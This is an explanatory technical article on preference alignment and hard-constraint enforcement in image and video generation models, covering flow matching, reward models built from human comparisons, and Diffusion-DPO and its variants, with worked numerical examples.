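# Enforcing output constraints and human preferences in image and video generation models

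## How image and video generators work, and what alignment and constraint mean for them

Image and video generation models are neural networks that turn a written prompt, sometimes with a reference picture, into a new image or clip. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures and footage, with the single objective of producing output that resembles the collection. Output can meet that objective and still displease the user, ignore half the prompt or break a technical specification. In their survey *Video Generation Models*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe that a freshly trained video model tends to reproduce the average web video, including its motion blur and static scenes.

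Resemblance can also hide factual errors. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained on computed solutions of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a shape like a butterfly's wings. The model's samples had this shape but did not obey the equations, and a program that later used them would have had no sign of the error.

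Researchers respond to this gap in two ways. Alignment, as the term is used for these models, makes the outputs that people want more likely. Constraint enforcement tries to make every output satisfy a stated condition. Both have well-developed counterparts in language models, but those methods do not transfer easily to images and video because of how the generators work.

### From noise to picture

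Most current systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image or video remains. Flow matching is a close relative with simpler mathematics, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, call it the dominant choice in recent image and video generators. Take a training picture x_0, written as a long list of numbers, and an equally long list of random Gaussian numbers x_1. For any time t between 0 and 1, mix them:

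x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

At t = 0 the mixture is the picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise, though some papers reverse this convention. The mixture moves between the two in a straight line at a constant velocity, x_1 − x_0. In training, the network receives the mixture x_t, the time t and the prompt, and learns to minimize the squared error between its output v and x_1 − x_0.

Different pairs of picture and noise can produce the same mixture x_t, so the model minimizes its error by predicting the average of x_1 − x_0 over all the pairs that could have done so, as *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) explains. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) points out that, because of this averaging, the finished model's paths generally curve even though every training path was straight. The sampler therefore needs to take short steps. To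 make a picture, it draws noise, sets t = 1 and repeats x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δv until t reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open image model in Liu and colleagues' experiments, takes 40 such steps by default.

At each point during sampling, the model's output v also gives an estimate of the final clean picture, the denoised estimate x_t − t v. If v were exactly x_1 − x_0, this estimate would equal x_0. Since v is an average, the estimate is also an average, taken over all clean pictures compatible with the current noisy state. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) rewrites the sampling step using this estimate. A step from time t to a lower noise level s gives (s/t) x_t + (1 − s/t) times the denoised estimate. Each step thus moves part of the way toward the current estimate, and then the network makes a new one.

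As a simple example of this averaging, suppose a dataset consists of single pixels, half black (−1) and half white (+1). The best possible denoised estimate is then tanh((1 − t) x_t / t²). For much of the process this estimate is grey, even though the dataset contains no grey pixels. At t = 0.9 with x_t = 0.3, it is about 0.04, a middling grey. At t = 0.5 with the same x_t, it is about 0.54. At t = 0.2 with x_t = 0.7, it is 1 (white) to many decimal places.

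### Latents and visual tokens

Few large generators work directly on pixels. An encoder network compresses each training picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, and the diffusion model learns to generate latents. A decoder network then turns a finished latent into pixels. The set of all possible latents is called latent space. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latent is a 4 × 64 × 64 array of 16,384 numbers, which the decoder expands into a 512 × 512 color image of 786,432 numbers. Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, point out that the denoiser is trained without the decoder, so its loss is not directly tied to the finished picture.

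Video encoders also compress time. *GRACE* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the first frame has its own time position, each later group of four frames shares one, and each latent cell covers 8 × 8 pixels. The open video model Wan therefore turns 81 frames into 21 latent time positions, according to *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026). HunyuanVideo 1.5 compresses height and width by a factor of 16 each and keeps 32 numbers per cell, according to *FrameForge* (2026). Those 32 numbers represent 3,072 color values, from a block of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames. Because the frames within a group share a time position, the latent has no separate place for a requirement about a single one of them. Li and colleagues note that the compression also makes motion harder to control precisely.

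Another family of generators outputs discrete visual tokens, much as a language model outputs pieces of words. A tokenizer divides the image into a grid and replaces each cell's features with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The model treats the grid as one sequence, row by row, predicts each entry from those before it, and passes the finished grid to a decoder. *SSD* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Janus-Pro, one of these models, uses 576 tokens per image.

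The similarity to text generation has limits. Xiang and colleagues replaced the second half of each row with random tokens while Janus-Pro was generating, and the picture stayed coherent wherever the token directly above was intact. A token's position in the picture evidently matters more than its position in the sequence. Training also introduces a weakness. During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding ones, but in use it must rely on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) takes this mismatch as its starting point.

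### The two tools in language models

Preference fine-tuning begins with a trained language model and human judgments, typically about which of two answers to a prompt is better. In the classic method, developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward, with a KL penalty that grows as its output distribution moves away from that of the reference model, the version from before this training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each answer against others for the same prompt. All these methods use the probability that the model assigns to an answer. For text, this takes little compute to calculate, because it is the product of the token probabilities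 and one pass through the network yields them all. The training makes bad answers less likely.

Constrained decoding restricts a model's output without changing its weights. Suppose a program needs a reply in JSON, a data format with a strict grammar. At each step of generation, software forbids every next token that would make a valid reply impossible, and the model picks from the rest. The model therefore cannot misplace a bracket, even if it gives that token a high probability. This guarantees only that the reply will parse, and its content may still be false. The guarantee also relies on the fact that, in text, a half-written reply either has some valid ending or has none.

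### Two targets

Let p(x) be the probability that the trained generator produces the output x, and r(x) a reward, meaning a number that a learned judge, a detector or a formula gives to that output. The usual goal of preference training is the tilted distribution, which is proportional to

p(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The number β > 0 is the weight of the KL penalty. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) proves the standard result behind this formula, that the tilted distribution is the unique maximizer of expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from p. A small β penalizes departure from the original model only lightly, so the reward dominates.

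Constraint enforcement has another goal, the restricted distribution. The feasible set is the set of all outputs that satisfy the condition. The restricted distribution equals p(x) rescaled to total 1 inside that set, and zero outside it. In *Predict-Project-Renoise*, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026) write it as p(x) times an indicator function, which is 1 for feasible outputs and 0 for others.

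To illustrate the difference, suppose a generator produces watermarked stock photographs with probability 0.5, clean daytime scenes with probability 0.3, and clean night scenes with probability 0.2. A rule forbids watermarks. For the tilted distribution, the reward is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for a watermarked one.

| | Watermarked | Clean, day | Clean, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
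| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.596 | 0.397 |
| Restricted | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With β = 1, about 27% of the pictures still carry a watermark, and with β = 0.2, about 0.7% do. No positive β brings the figure to zero, because exp(r/β) is finite, and reweighting by a finite factor cannot reduce a probability of one half to zero. Even a perfectly optimized model therefore still produces some watermarks. At β = 1, the tilted distribution scores 0.62 on the objective of reward minus KL penalty, while the restricted one scores only 0.31, because removing the last watermarks adds more KL penalty than reward.

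A soft constraint penalizes violations, which makes them rarer but still possible. A hard constraint is one that every output must satisfy, to a stated numerical tolerance. *HardFlow* (2025) describes hard constraints as inviolable conditions that determine whether a sample is valid. The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers and solvers stop before reaching an exact solution. In their experiments, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe counted a sample as feasible if its violation score was at most 4 × 10⁻⁶ in two-dimensional test problems, and at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ for an equation that describes chaotic waves. An intermediate kind of constraint, used in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026), only has to hold with at least a chosen probability.

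In the table, lowering β brings the reward-based target close to the restricted one, but only because every permitted picture gets the same reward. Suppose the judge prefers dark pictures and gives night scenes a higher reward of 1.5. At β = 0.2, night scenes then rise to 89% of the output and day scenes fall to 11%, even though day scenes broke no rule. Restriction keeps the ratio of day to night scenes at three to two regardless of the judge's preferences.

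The simplest way to sample from the restricted distribution is to generate outputs and discard those that break the condition. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, confirm that this method, rejection sampling, is exact, and note that each accepted sample takes about 1/ρ runs if the model meets the condition with probability ρ. The watermark example would need about two runs per picture. A condition that holds once in a million outputs would need about a million, and an exact equation on continuous values may have probability zero. Filtering the training data instead of the outputs is less reliable because, as *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* points out, a network of limited capacity can break a rule that all its training examples obeyed.

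According to Moitra and colleagues, sampling from the tilted distribution is also computationally intractable in the worst case, even for some very simple rewards. One example is a reward that falls with the squared distance between a single weighted sum of the output's values and a target, which is roughly a soft version of a numerical specification. Practical methods therefore approximate the tilted distribution, and the quality of the approximation has to be measured.

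### What stands in the way of the transfer

**The likelihood of an image is expensive.** Preference methods for text lean on the probability of an output, and a flow-matching model does not report one. To recover it for a picture x_0, one must run the flow from the picture to its noise x_1 and add up how much the flow spreads or squeezes nearby points on the way:

log p(x_0) = log p_noise(x_1) + ∫ div v(x_t, t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

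Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, report that one accurate likelihood value usually takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations. Computing the divergence term exactly adds further work, which grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. Their method cuts the evaluations by two orders of magnitude, but they demonstrate it only on images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. Token-based generators avoid the problem, and Li and colleagues note that DPO and similar algorithms apply to them directly. Most open video models, however, are diffusion models.

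**A condition has no clear truth value for a half-denoised image.** "Exactly three apples" is true or false of a finished picture, but not of a field of noise. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe describe conditions on noisy states as ill-conditioned or undefined. Testing the denoised estimate instead can mislead the sampler, as the single-pixel dataset shows. If the condition is that a pixel be pure black or pure white, and the score is the square of the pixel's value, every finished output scores 1. The grey estimate at t = 0.9 scores about 0.001, which would indicate a near-certain violation even though none is possible.

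The sampler needs a forecast over all the clean pictures that could still emerge. For restriction, this is the chance of ending in the feasible set, and for tilting, it is the average of exp(r/β). *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes the two usual approximations. One scores the denoised estimate, which introduces bias at high noise. The other finishes the picture many times from the same intermediate state and averages the results, which takes many times more computation.

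Kim saw the effect of this bias on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where a single guided step from two existing methods raised a human-preference score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. The methods are therefore weaker early in denoising, when the coarse layout of a picture settles. Waiting until there is less noise does not always help. In generating 3D room layouts, *iADD* (2026) found that the size and position of objects were often unrecoverable even midway through denoising.

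**Conditions apply to pixels, but the model works in latents.** A rule such as "this region must match the reference photograph" cannot be expressed directly in latent space. Zampini and colleagues get around this by decoding the latent during sampling, checking the picture and passing the correction back through the decoder. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* shows how much precision this approach can lose. With a bedroom generator that works directly on pixels, its method kept a 50 × 70 pixel region within a small tolerance of the reference, even in a short run of 50 steps. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same condition produced a distinct region in the right place, but it was blurred and off-color. The paper attributes this to the decoder, which maps many latents to similar pictures and reconstructs imperfectly. But the method tests its condition on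 the decoded picture, so a blurred region means that the sampler failed to meet the condition. Either no latent decodes to that exact region, or the step-by-step corrections were too crude to find one.

**Video errors accumulate.** *VIGOR* (2026) distinguishes video models that denoise all frames of a clip together from those that generate frames in sequence to allow streaming. In a sequential model, each new frame builds on earlier ones, so a slightly wrong face in one frame becomes the starting point for the next. Li and colleagues describe small frame-level errors that grow into artifacts not visible in short clips, such as slow drift in a character's identity. Even without drift, a longer video is more likely to violate a soft constraint. If each frame independently had a 99.9% chance of meeting a condition, an 81-frame clip would have a 92% chance of containing no violations, but a minute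 of footage at 24 frames per second would have only a 24% chance.

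## Turning human judgments of images and videos into a reward

The tilted distribution needs a reward r(x) for every output. If the goal is a certain image size, a program can compute the reward. No formula measures whether a picture is pleasing, so developers train a reward model on human judgments.

### From a comparison to a score

Usually an annotator compares two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give its standard form:

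P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the network gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.69. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice. It is 0.37 if the annotator picked A and 1.17 if they picked B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

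Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so no particular score means that a picture is acceptable. The differences also reflect how many people prefer one picture more than how much better it is. If seven in ten people prefer A, the best-fitting difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether they find A slightly better or far better. A small flaw that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger difference than a bold style that divides opinion.

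When two outputs are compared, often neither is better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, let annotators declare ties when they collected data for VideoReward, a reward model for video. A plain Bradley-Terry model gave many of the tied pairs clearly different scores, so the researchers switched to a version that includes ties as a third outcome, with a parameter θ that sets how likely they are. At their setting, θ = 5, two clips with equal scores tie with probability two-thirds. On visual quality, the change raised accuracy over all pairs, including ties, from 52% to 61% and hardly affected accuracy on pairs with a clear winner.

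Annotators can also score each output separately. VideoReward's annotators did both, and the model trained on their comparisons predicted human choices better than the one trained on their scores at every dataset size. Liu and colleagues explain that people can still tell apart two clips they scored the same. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) favors separate scores, because the reward model trained on them led to images with finer texture and fewer artifacts. The two findings are compatible, since the first is about predicting choices and the second is about the quality of the generated images. Separate scores also record whether both images are bad, which a comparison leaves out. But *Z-Reward* (2026) notes that annotators can adjust their scores by comparing several images for the same prompt, while the reward model must score each image alone.

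### Whose preferences

A reward model learns the preferences of the people who supplied the judgments. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) compares the main early datasets: ImageReward has 137,000 choices made by experts, Pick-a-Pic has 584,000 made by users of a web application, and the paper's own dataset, HPDv2, has 798,000 made by experts. For most of HPDv2, only one annotator ranked each set of four images, and each ranking counted as six comparisons.

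In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a successor to HPDv2 with 1.17 million comparisons and stricter controls. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs, and 9 to 19 annotators judged each new pair. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in HPDv2. For training, the researchers kept only pairs with a confidence level above 95%, and added choices that users of the image service Midjourney had made among its outputs. The reward therefore mostly reflects clear-cut cases, judged by people whose taste resembles that of the artists.

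Human judgments also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Annotators for the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* judged images first on agreement with the prompt, then on structural distortion, texture and beauty, in that order, so a beautiful picture of the wrong subject would lose to a plainer picture of the right one.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, instead used about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where people compare the outputs of image generators without knowing which model made them. To test whether more votes helped, they trained the same generator with reward models built on different numbers of votes. With 10,000 votes, a judge model chose the trained generator's images over the original's in 54% of comparisons. This rose to 61% with 100,000 votes and 64% with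 the full set. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes, although each figure is from a single training run.

### What different reward models can detect

The early reward models start from image-text encoders such as CLIP, which convert a picture and a caption into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match. PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic) and the first two versions of HPS fine-tune CLIP on preference pairs, and ImageReward does the same with an encoder called BLIP. Su and colleagues tested these models by pairing each picture with one right and one wrong caption. When the wrong caption mentioned an extra object or attribute, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 chose the right caption 82% to 96% of the time. When the captions differed in the positions of objects, accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, about the 50% expected from random guessing, so these models give almost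 no signal about, for example, whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate.

HPSv3 replaces the encoder with a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, and adds a small network that outputs a score. It reached 79% and 86% on the two position tests, but only 63% on one of the counting tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model with no preference training, scored higher on nearly all the tests, including 97% on the position test where HPSv3 scored 86%. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens visual understanding. Their comparison may overstate the loss, because Ma, Shui and colleagues say they built HPSv3 from the older Qwen2-VL-7B. However, Su and colleagues also trained a third model, Qwen3-2B, on preference pairs, and it too lost visual understanding.

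Their explanation is that the preferred image in a pair often differs from the other in sharpness and style as well as content, so a network can predict many choices from looks alone. They therefore added training pairs with one picture and two captions, which made up 24% of the training data. The score can be written as a(x) + m(x, c), where a depends only on the picture x, and m on how well it matches the caption c. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so a(x) cancels and the added pairs train only m. The resulting model predicted preferences about as well as HPSv3 and was better at selecting accurate pictures. When it chose the best of 50 candidates from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of the choices passed GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colors and positions, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model.

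A multimodal model can also act as a judge by answering questions. Ban and colleagues describe UnifiedReward as using a single model both to interpret images and to judge generated ones. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to answer 61 yes/no questions about an image or 64 about a video, such as whether the movement is smooth. The reward is a weighted sum of the "yes" answers, with weights fitted to human choices, so a developer can trace a low score to particular questions.

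Fixed questions cannot cover the details of every prompt, so Ban and colleagues had a language model write a separate checklist for each one, with 18 questions on average. The reward is the share of questions answered "yes". If a picture lacks the requested dog, for example, the question about the dog's color automatically counts as failed. A generator could satisfy this checklist and still add things the prompt didn't request, so a second list penalizes such additions, but only for prompts that call for strict adherence. The researchers acknowledge that no human annotators audited the first list's questions, so errors in them may affect the reward.

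Object detectors give narrower but more repeatable checks. A detector draws a labeled box around each object it recognizes, and a program can then count the boxes, compare their positions and check colors. GenEval uses checks of this kind. Such checks miss any flaw their rules don't cover. Su and colleagues show an image with the four stop signs requested in the prompt, but with some distortions. A check based only on the count would give it a perfect score.

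Similar rules can score text in images. In one reward used by Ban and colleagues, a model transcribes the text in the picture without seeing the prompt. The reward gives 0.5 for an exact match, up to 0.3 for similar spelling, and up to 0.2 for the share of requested words that appear. A sign that should read "OPEN LATE" but reads "OPEN LATTE" would score less than 0.4.

### How well the scores match human choices

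Researchers usually measure a reward model by how often it picks the same winner as people in pairs kept out of training. The table gives each model's accuracy on its developers' own test set, with ties excluded for the last two models.

| Reward model | Judgments collected | Who judged | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 choices | Experts | – | 65.1% |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 choices | Web users | – | 70.5% |
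| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,000 choices | Experts | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million choices | Screened annotators, Midjourney users | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| VideoReward (2025) | 182,000 video pairs | Hired annotators | – | 73.6% |
| VisionReward (2026) | 5 million yes/no answers | Trained annotators | 89% | 59.5% images, 72.1% videos |

The rows are not directly comparable. VisionReward's 89% is agreement on narrow questions, which are easier to settle than overall preference. Scores also depend on the test set. HPSv3 scores 85.4% on HPDv2's test pairs but only 66.8% on ImageReward's.

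VisionReward's low figure for images may be the most relevant one for training. Its test pairs all came from one generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and none of the other reward models tested on them exceeded 58%. Methods such as GRPO also compare one generator's outputs for the same prompt, which differ only slightly. Ranking whole generators is easier because errors on individual pictures average out. HPSv3's ranking of eleven generators, for example, correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking.

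Human disagreement also limits accuracy. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.49. Much of the disagreement was evidently about whether either image was better.

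Reward models also become outdated. VideoScore, an earlier video reward model, matched human choices on 72% of pairs of two-second clips, mostly from older generators. Liu and colleagues measured 50% agreement on newer, longer clips, which is no better than chance.

### Why video needs several scores

A clip can have beautiful frames but barely move, or move smoothly while showing the wrong action. VideoReward therefore gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. If the model computes all three from a single internal summary, a clip's visual-quality score can change with the prompt. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues compute the visual and motion scores at positions in the input before the prompt, where the network has access only to the video, and the text-alignment score after the prompt. Accuracy was 76% for visual quality, 75% for motion quality and 72%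 for text alignment.

*Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao et al., 2026) uses six rewards to train LingBot-Video, an open video model intended for robotics.

| Reward | How it is computed | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | HPSv3 scores for the frames | Blur, artifacts, low resolution |
| Text alignment | A multimodal model answers questions about the time window of each action | Missing or invented actions |
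| Amount of motion | A multimodal model rates motion from 1 to 5 | Nearly static clips |
| Motion coherence | An estimate of the real speed of the motion | Unintended slow motion |
| Human motion | A model fine-tuned on examples of body errors | Extra limbs, deformed hands and faces |
| Physical plausibility | An evaluator checks sampled frames against the caption | Objects that vanish, overlap or move without cause; unfinished tasks |

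Training needs one number per clip, so the researchers combine the six rewards. For each reward, they subtract the average over the clips made for the same prompt, divide by the standard deviation, and multiply by a weight, then add the results. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a reward with a wide numerical range from dominating, but a weighted sum can still hide a serious failure. If every weight is 1, a clip that is one standard deviation above average on five rewards and two below on physical plausibility has a total of +3, so training would make clips like it more likely.

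Such conflicts occur in practice. In one training run by Liu and colleagues that weighted VideoReward's three scores equally, the new model beat the original in 88% of comparisons on visual quality and 91% on motion, but only 28% on text alignment. The average of 69% would suggest a clear improvement. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the video generator CogVideoX-5B on pairs chosen by VisionReward's total score. The total rose from 4.30 to 4.52, but text alignment fell from 1.73 to 1.70 and the movement score from 0.053 to 0.034. Objects kept their shapes better, but this seems to be partly because the clips had less movement. Li and colleagues describe this trade-off between stability and expressiveness as a general difficulty in video.

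In 28% of those training pairs, the preferred clip was worse in at least one dimension. Xu and colleagues repeated the training using only pairs in which the preferred clip was at least as good in every dimension. Text alignment then rose to 1.77 and the total to 4.57, but movement was 0.042, still below its original level. VisionReward both chose the pairs and scored the results, so these figures do not show whether people would notice the difference.

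Ban and colleagues tried another alternative to summing the rewards. When a detector finds a known flaw, such as garbled text, it cancels any positive preference reward, but images without the flaw get no bonus. The judge model chose the resulting images over the original generator's in 63% of comparisons, against 53% when the detector's output was just another term in the sum. This method is still a soft constraint because it removes the reward for a flawed image but doesn't prevent the generator from producing one.

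## Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on human comparisons, without a reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023, and Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO. Most later pair-based methods for images and video modify the Diffusion-DPO loss.

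### From text to images

The derivation starts from the tilted distribution, in which the ideal model p(x) is proportional to p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β), where p_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log [p(x) / p_ref(x)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Any fine-tuned generator therefore implies a reward, which is high for outputs that it produces more often than the reference model does. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both outputs in a pair have the same prompt, so the constant cancels. For a preferred output w, a rejected output l and a model p_θ in training, the loss is

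L = −log σ( β log [p_θ(w) / p_ref(w)] − β log [p_θ(l) / p_ref(l)] )

All four probabilities are easy to compute for text. A diffusion model, however, can reach the same picture from noise along many paths, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes this total as intractable. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, add that training on it would mean sending gradients back through the whole chain of denoising steps, which would use a lot of memory.

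Diffusion-DPO replaces the probabilities with something cheaper. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, retrace the argument:

1. Compare whole paths x_0, x_1, …, x_T instead of finished pictures, where T is the number of denoising steps. The KL divergence between two models' paths is at least as large as the divergence between their pictures, so a penalty on the first also limits the second.
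2. Split each path into steps. The log ratio of two path probabilities is a sum of T terms, log [p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t)]. Each step follows a Gaussian distribution, whose logarithm is a squared distance plus a constant.
3. Move the average outside. The loss now contains an average over paths inside the function −log σ. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is no larger than the average of its values. Training can minimize the latter, an upper bound, by drawing one random step at a time.
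4. Substitute simpler paths. Nobody knows by which paths the model would have reached a given picture, so Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to the picture, as in ordinary training. This substitution is an approximation, and after it the loss is no longer strictly an upper bound.

Each log ratio then becomes a difference in denoising error. Let e_θ(x) be the squared error of the model in training when it predicts the noise in a noisy copy of x (or the velocity, in flow matching), and e_ref(x) the reference model's error on the same copy. The final loss is

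L = −log σ( −B [ (e_θ(w) − e_ref(w)) − (e_θ(l) − e_ref(l)) ] )

The scale factor B combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss is lower when the model improves on the reference model more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Each update needs only four network passes per pair, one for each combination of image and model.

### A falling loss and a worse model

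This loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in error. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on both images and B is 100. Training begins with a copy of the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the error is 0.104 on the preferred image and 0.120 on the rejected one. The bracket is 0.004 − 0.020 = −0.016, and the loss is −log σ(1.6), or about 0.184. The loss has fallen even though the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image. An error of 0.084 on the preferred image and 0.100 on the rejected one would give the same loss.

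Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, saw this happen when they trained Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters. The loss dropped sharply while the errors on both preferred and rejected clips rose, and the generated videos developed a grid-like blur. They argue that errors tend to grow unless something constrains them. The factor that scales each update also shrinks as the gap widens, from 50 to 17 in the example above, so each update does less to correct the errors.

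Other researchers find the same weakness. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that penalizing the rejected image too heavily can also worsen the preferred one. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a toy test in which all realistic data lie on a thin surface and DPO pushed samples well off it. The problem also occurs in language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both answers toward zero. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies attribute the problem to pairs in which the two answers are very similar.

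Du and colleagues' Reg-DPO adds the term r · e_θ(w) to the loss. This term is ordinary supervised training on the preferred clip, weighted by r. With r = 50, the bad outcome in the example lowers the total loss from 5.69 to 5.38, while the good outcome lowers it to 4.38. The term therefore makes the bad outcome much less favorable but does not rule it out. In their experiments, small values of r only slowed the decline in quality. Quality stopped falling once r was about as large as the factor that scales DPO's updates, and at higher values the error on preferred clips dropped below the reference model's.

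Annotators comparing video quality preferred Reg-DPO's clips 53% of the time and plain DPO's 26% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On a second, more varied dataset, the figures were 34% and 20%. Supervised training alone made the clips more static. Despite its instability, plain DPO still beat the original model, by 56% to 29%.

### Results on images

Wallace and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, an enlarged version of the dataset of web users' choices, which had 851,293 pairs after ties were removed. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the released models. Diffusion-DPO raised the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.085 to 0.297 on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts. On the GenEval accuracy test, the same model's score rose only from 42.3% to 43.0%, and the larger Stable Diffusion XL's from 55.6% to 58.0%. Training on pairs alone could therefore shift a diffusion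 model toward human taste, but it improved accuracy much less.

Li, Xu and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning and with their own variant, DMPO, on the same prompts:

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2066 | −0.148 | 0.2203 | 0.511 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2124 | 0.495 | 0.2224 | 0.583 |
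| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2106 | 0.075 | 0.2256 | 0.758 |
| DMPO | 0.2165 | 0.542 | 0.2264 | 0.856 |

Supervised fine-tuning beat Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but lost to it on the newer Stable Diffusion XL. This is probably because most of the dataset's images come from generators better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that model improves a lot by copying them. Stable Diffusion XL probably gains less from copying and more from the comparisons between preferred and rejected images.

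Li, Xu and colleagues show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimizes the forward KL divergence between the ideal model and the trained one, which heavily penalizes the trained model for missing any kind of output that people like. A model that cannot match the ideal exactly then spreads its outputs too widely. DMPO instead minimizes the reverse divergence, which penalizes outputs that the ideal model would rarely produce, so the trained model concentrates on the most popular kind. This could reduce variety, which scores for single images do not measure.

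If u is the quantity inside σ in the Diffusion-DPO loss, the DMPO loss is

σ(u) log [σ(u) / (1 − α)] + σ(−u) log [σ(−u) / α]

At the paper's setting of α = 0.01, the DMPO loss is lowest at u ≈ 4.6 and rises if the gap widens further, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as u grows. But u still measures only the gap, so in the worked example the DMPO loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.33 even though denoising gets worse.

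The researchers checked the scores against 1,500 human judgments of images that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for 100 prompts. DMPO beat every rival on overall preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt. Its lead may be smaller on better generators. DMPO had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO on 73% of Pick-a-Pic prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on only 51.5% with Stable Diffusion XL. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it is not an independent measure of these models.

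### Fewer labels, or none

*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the human data to 50,000 pairs, about 6% of the usual amount. A model is trained on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO. The model then generates eight images for each new prompt and ranks them by its own implied reward, which is the drop in denoising error relative to the reference model, averaged over ten random draws of noise. The best and worst images form a new pair, and training continues on a mixture of new and human pairs.

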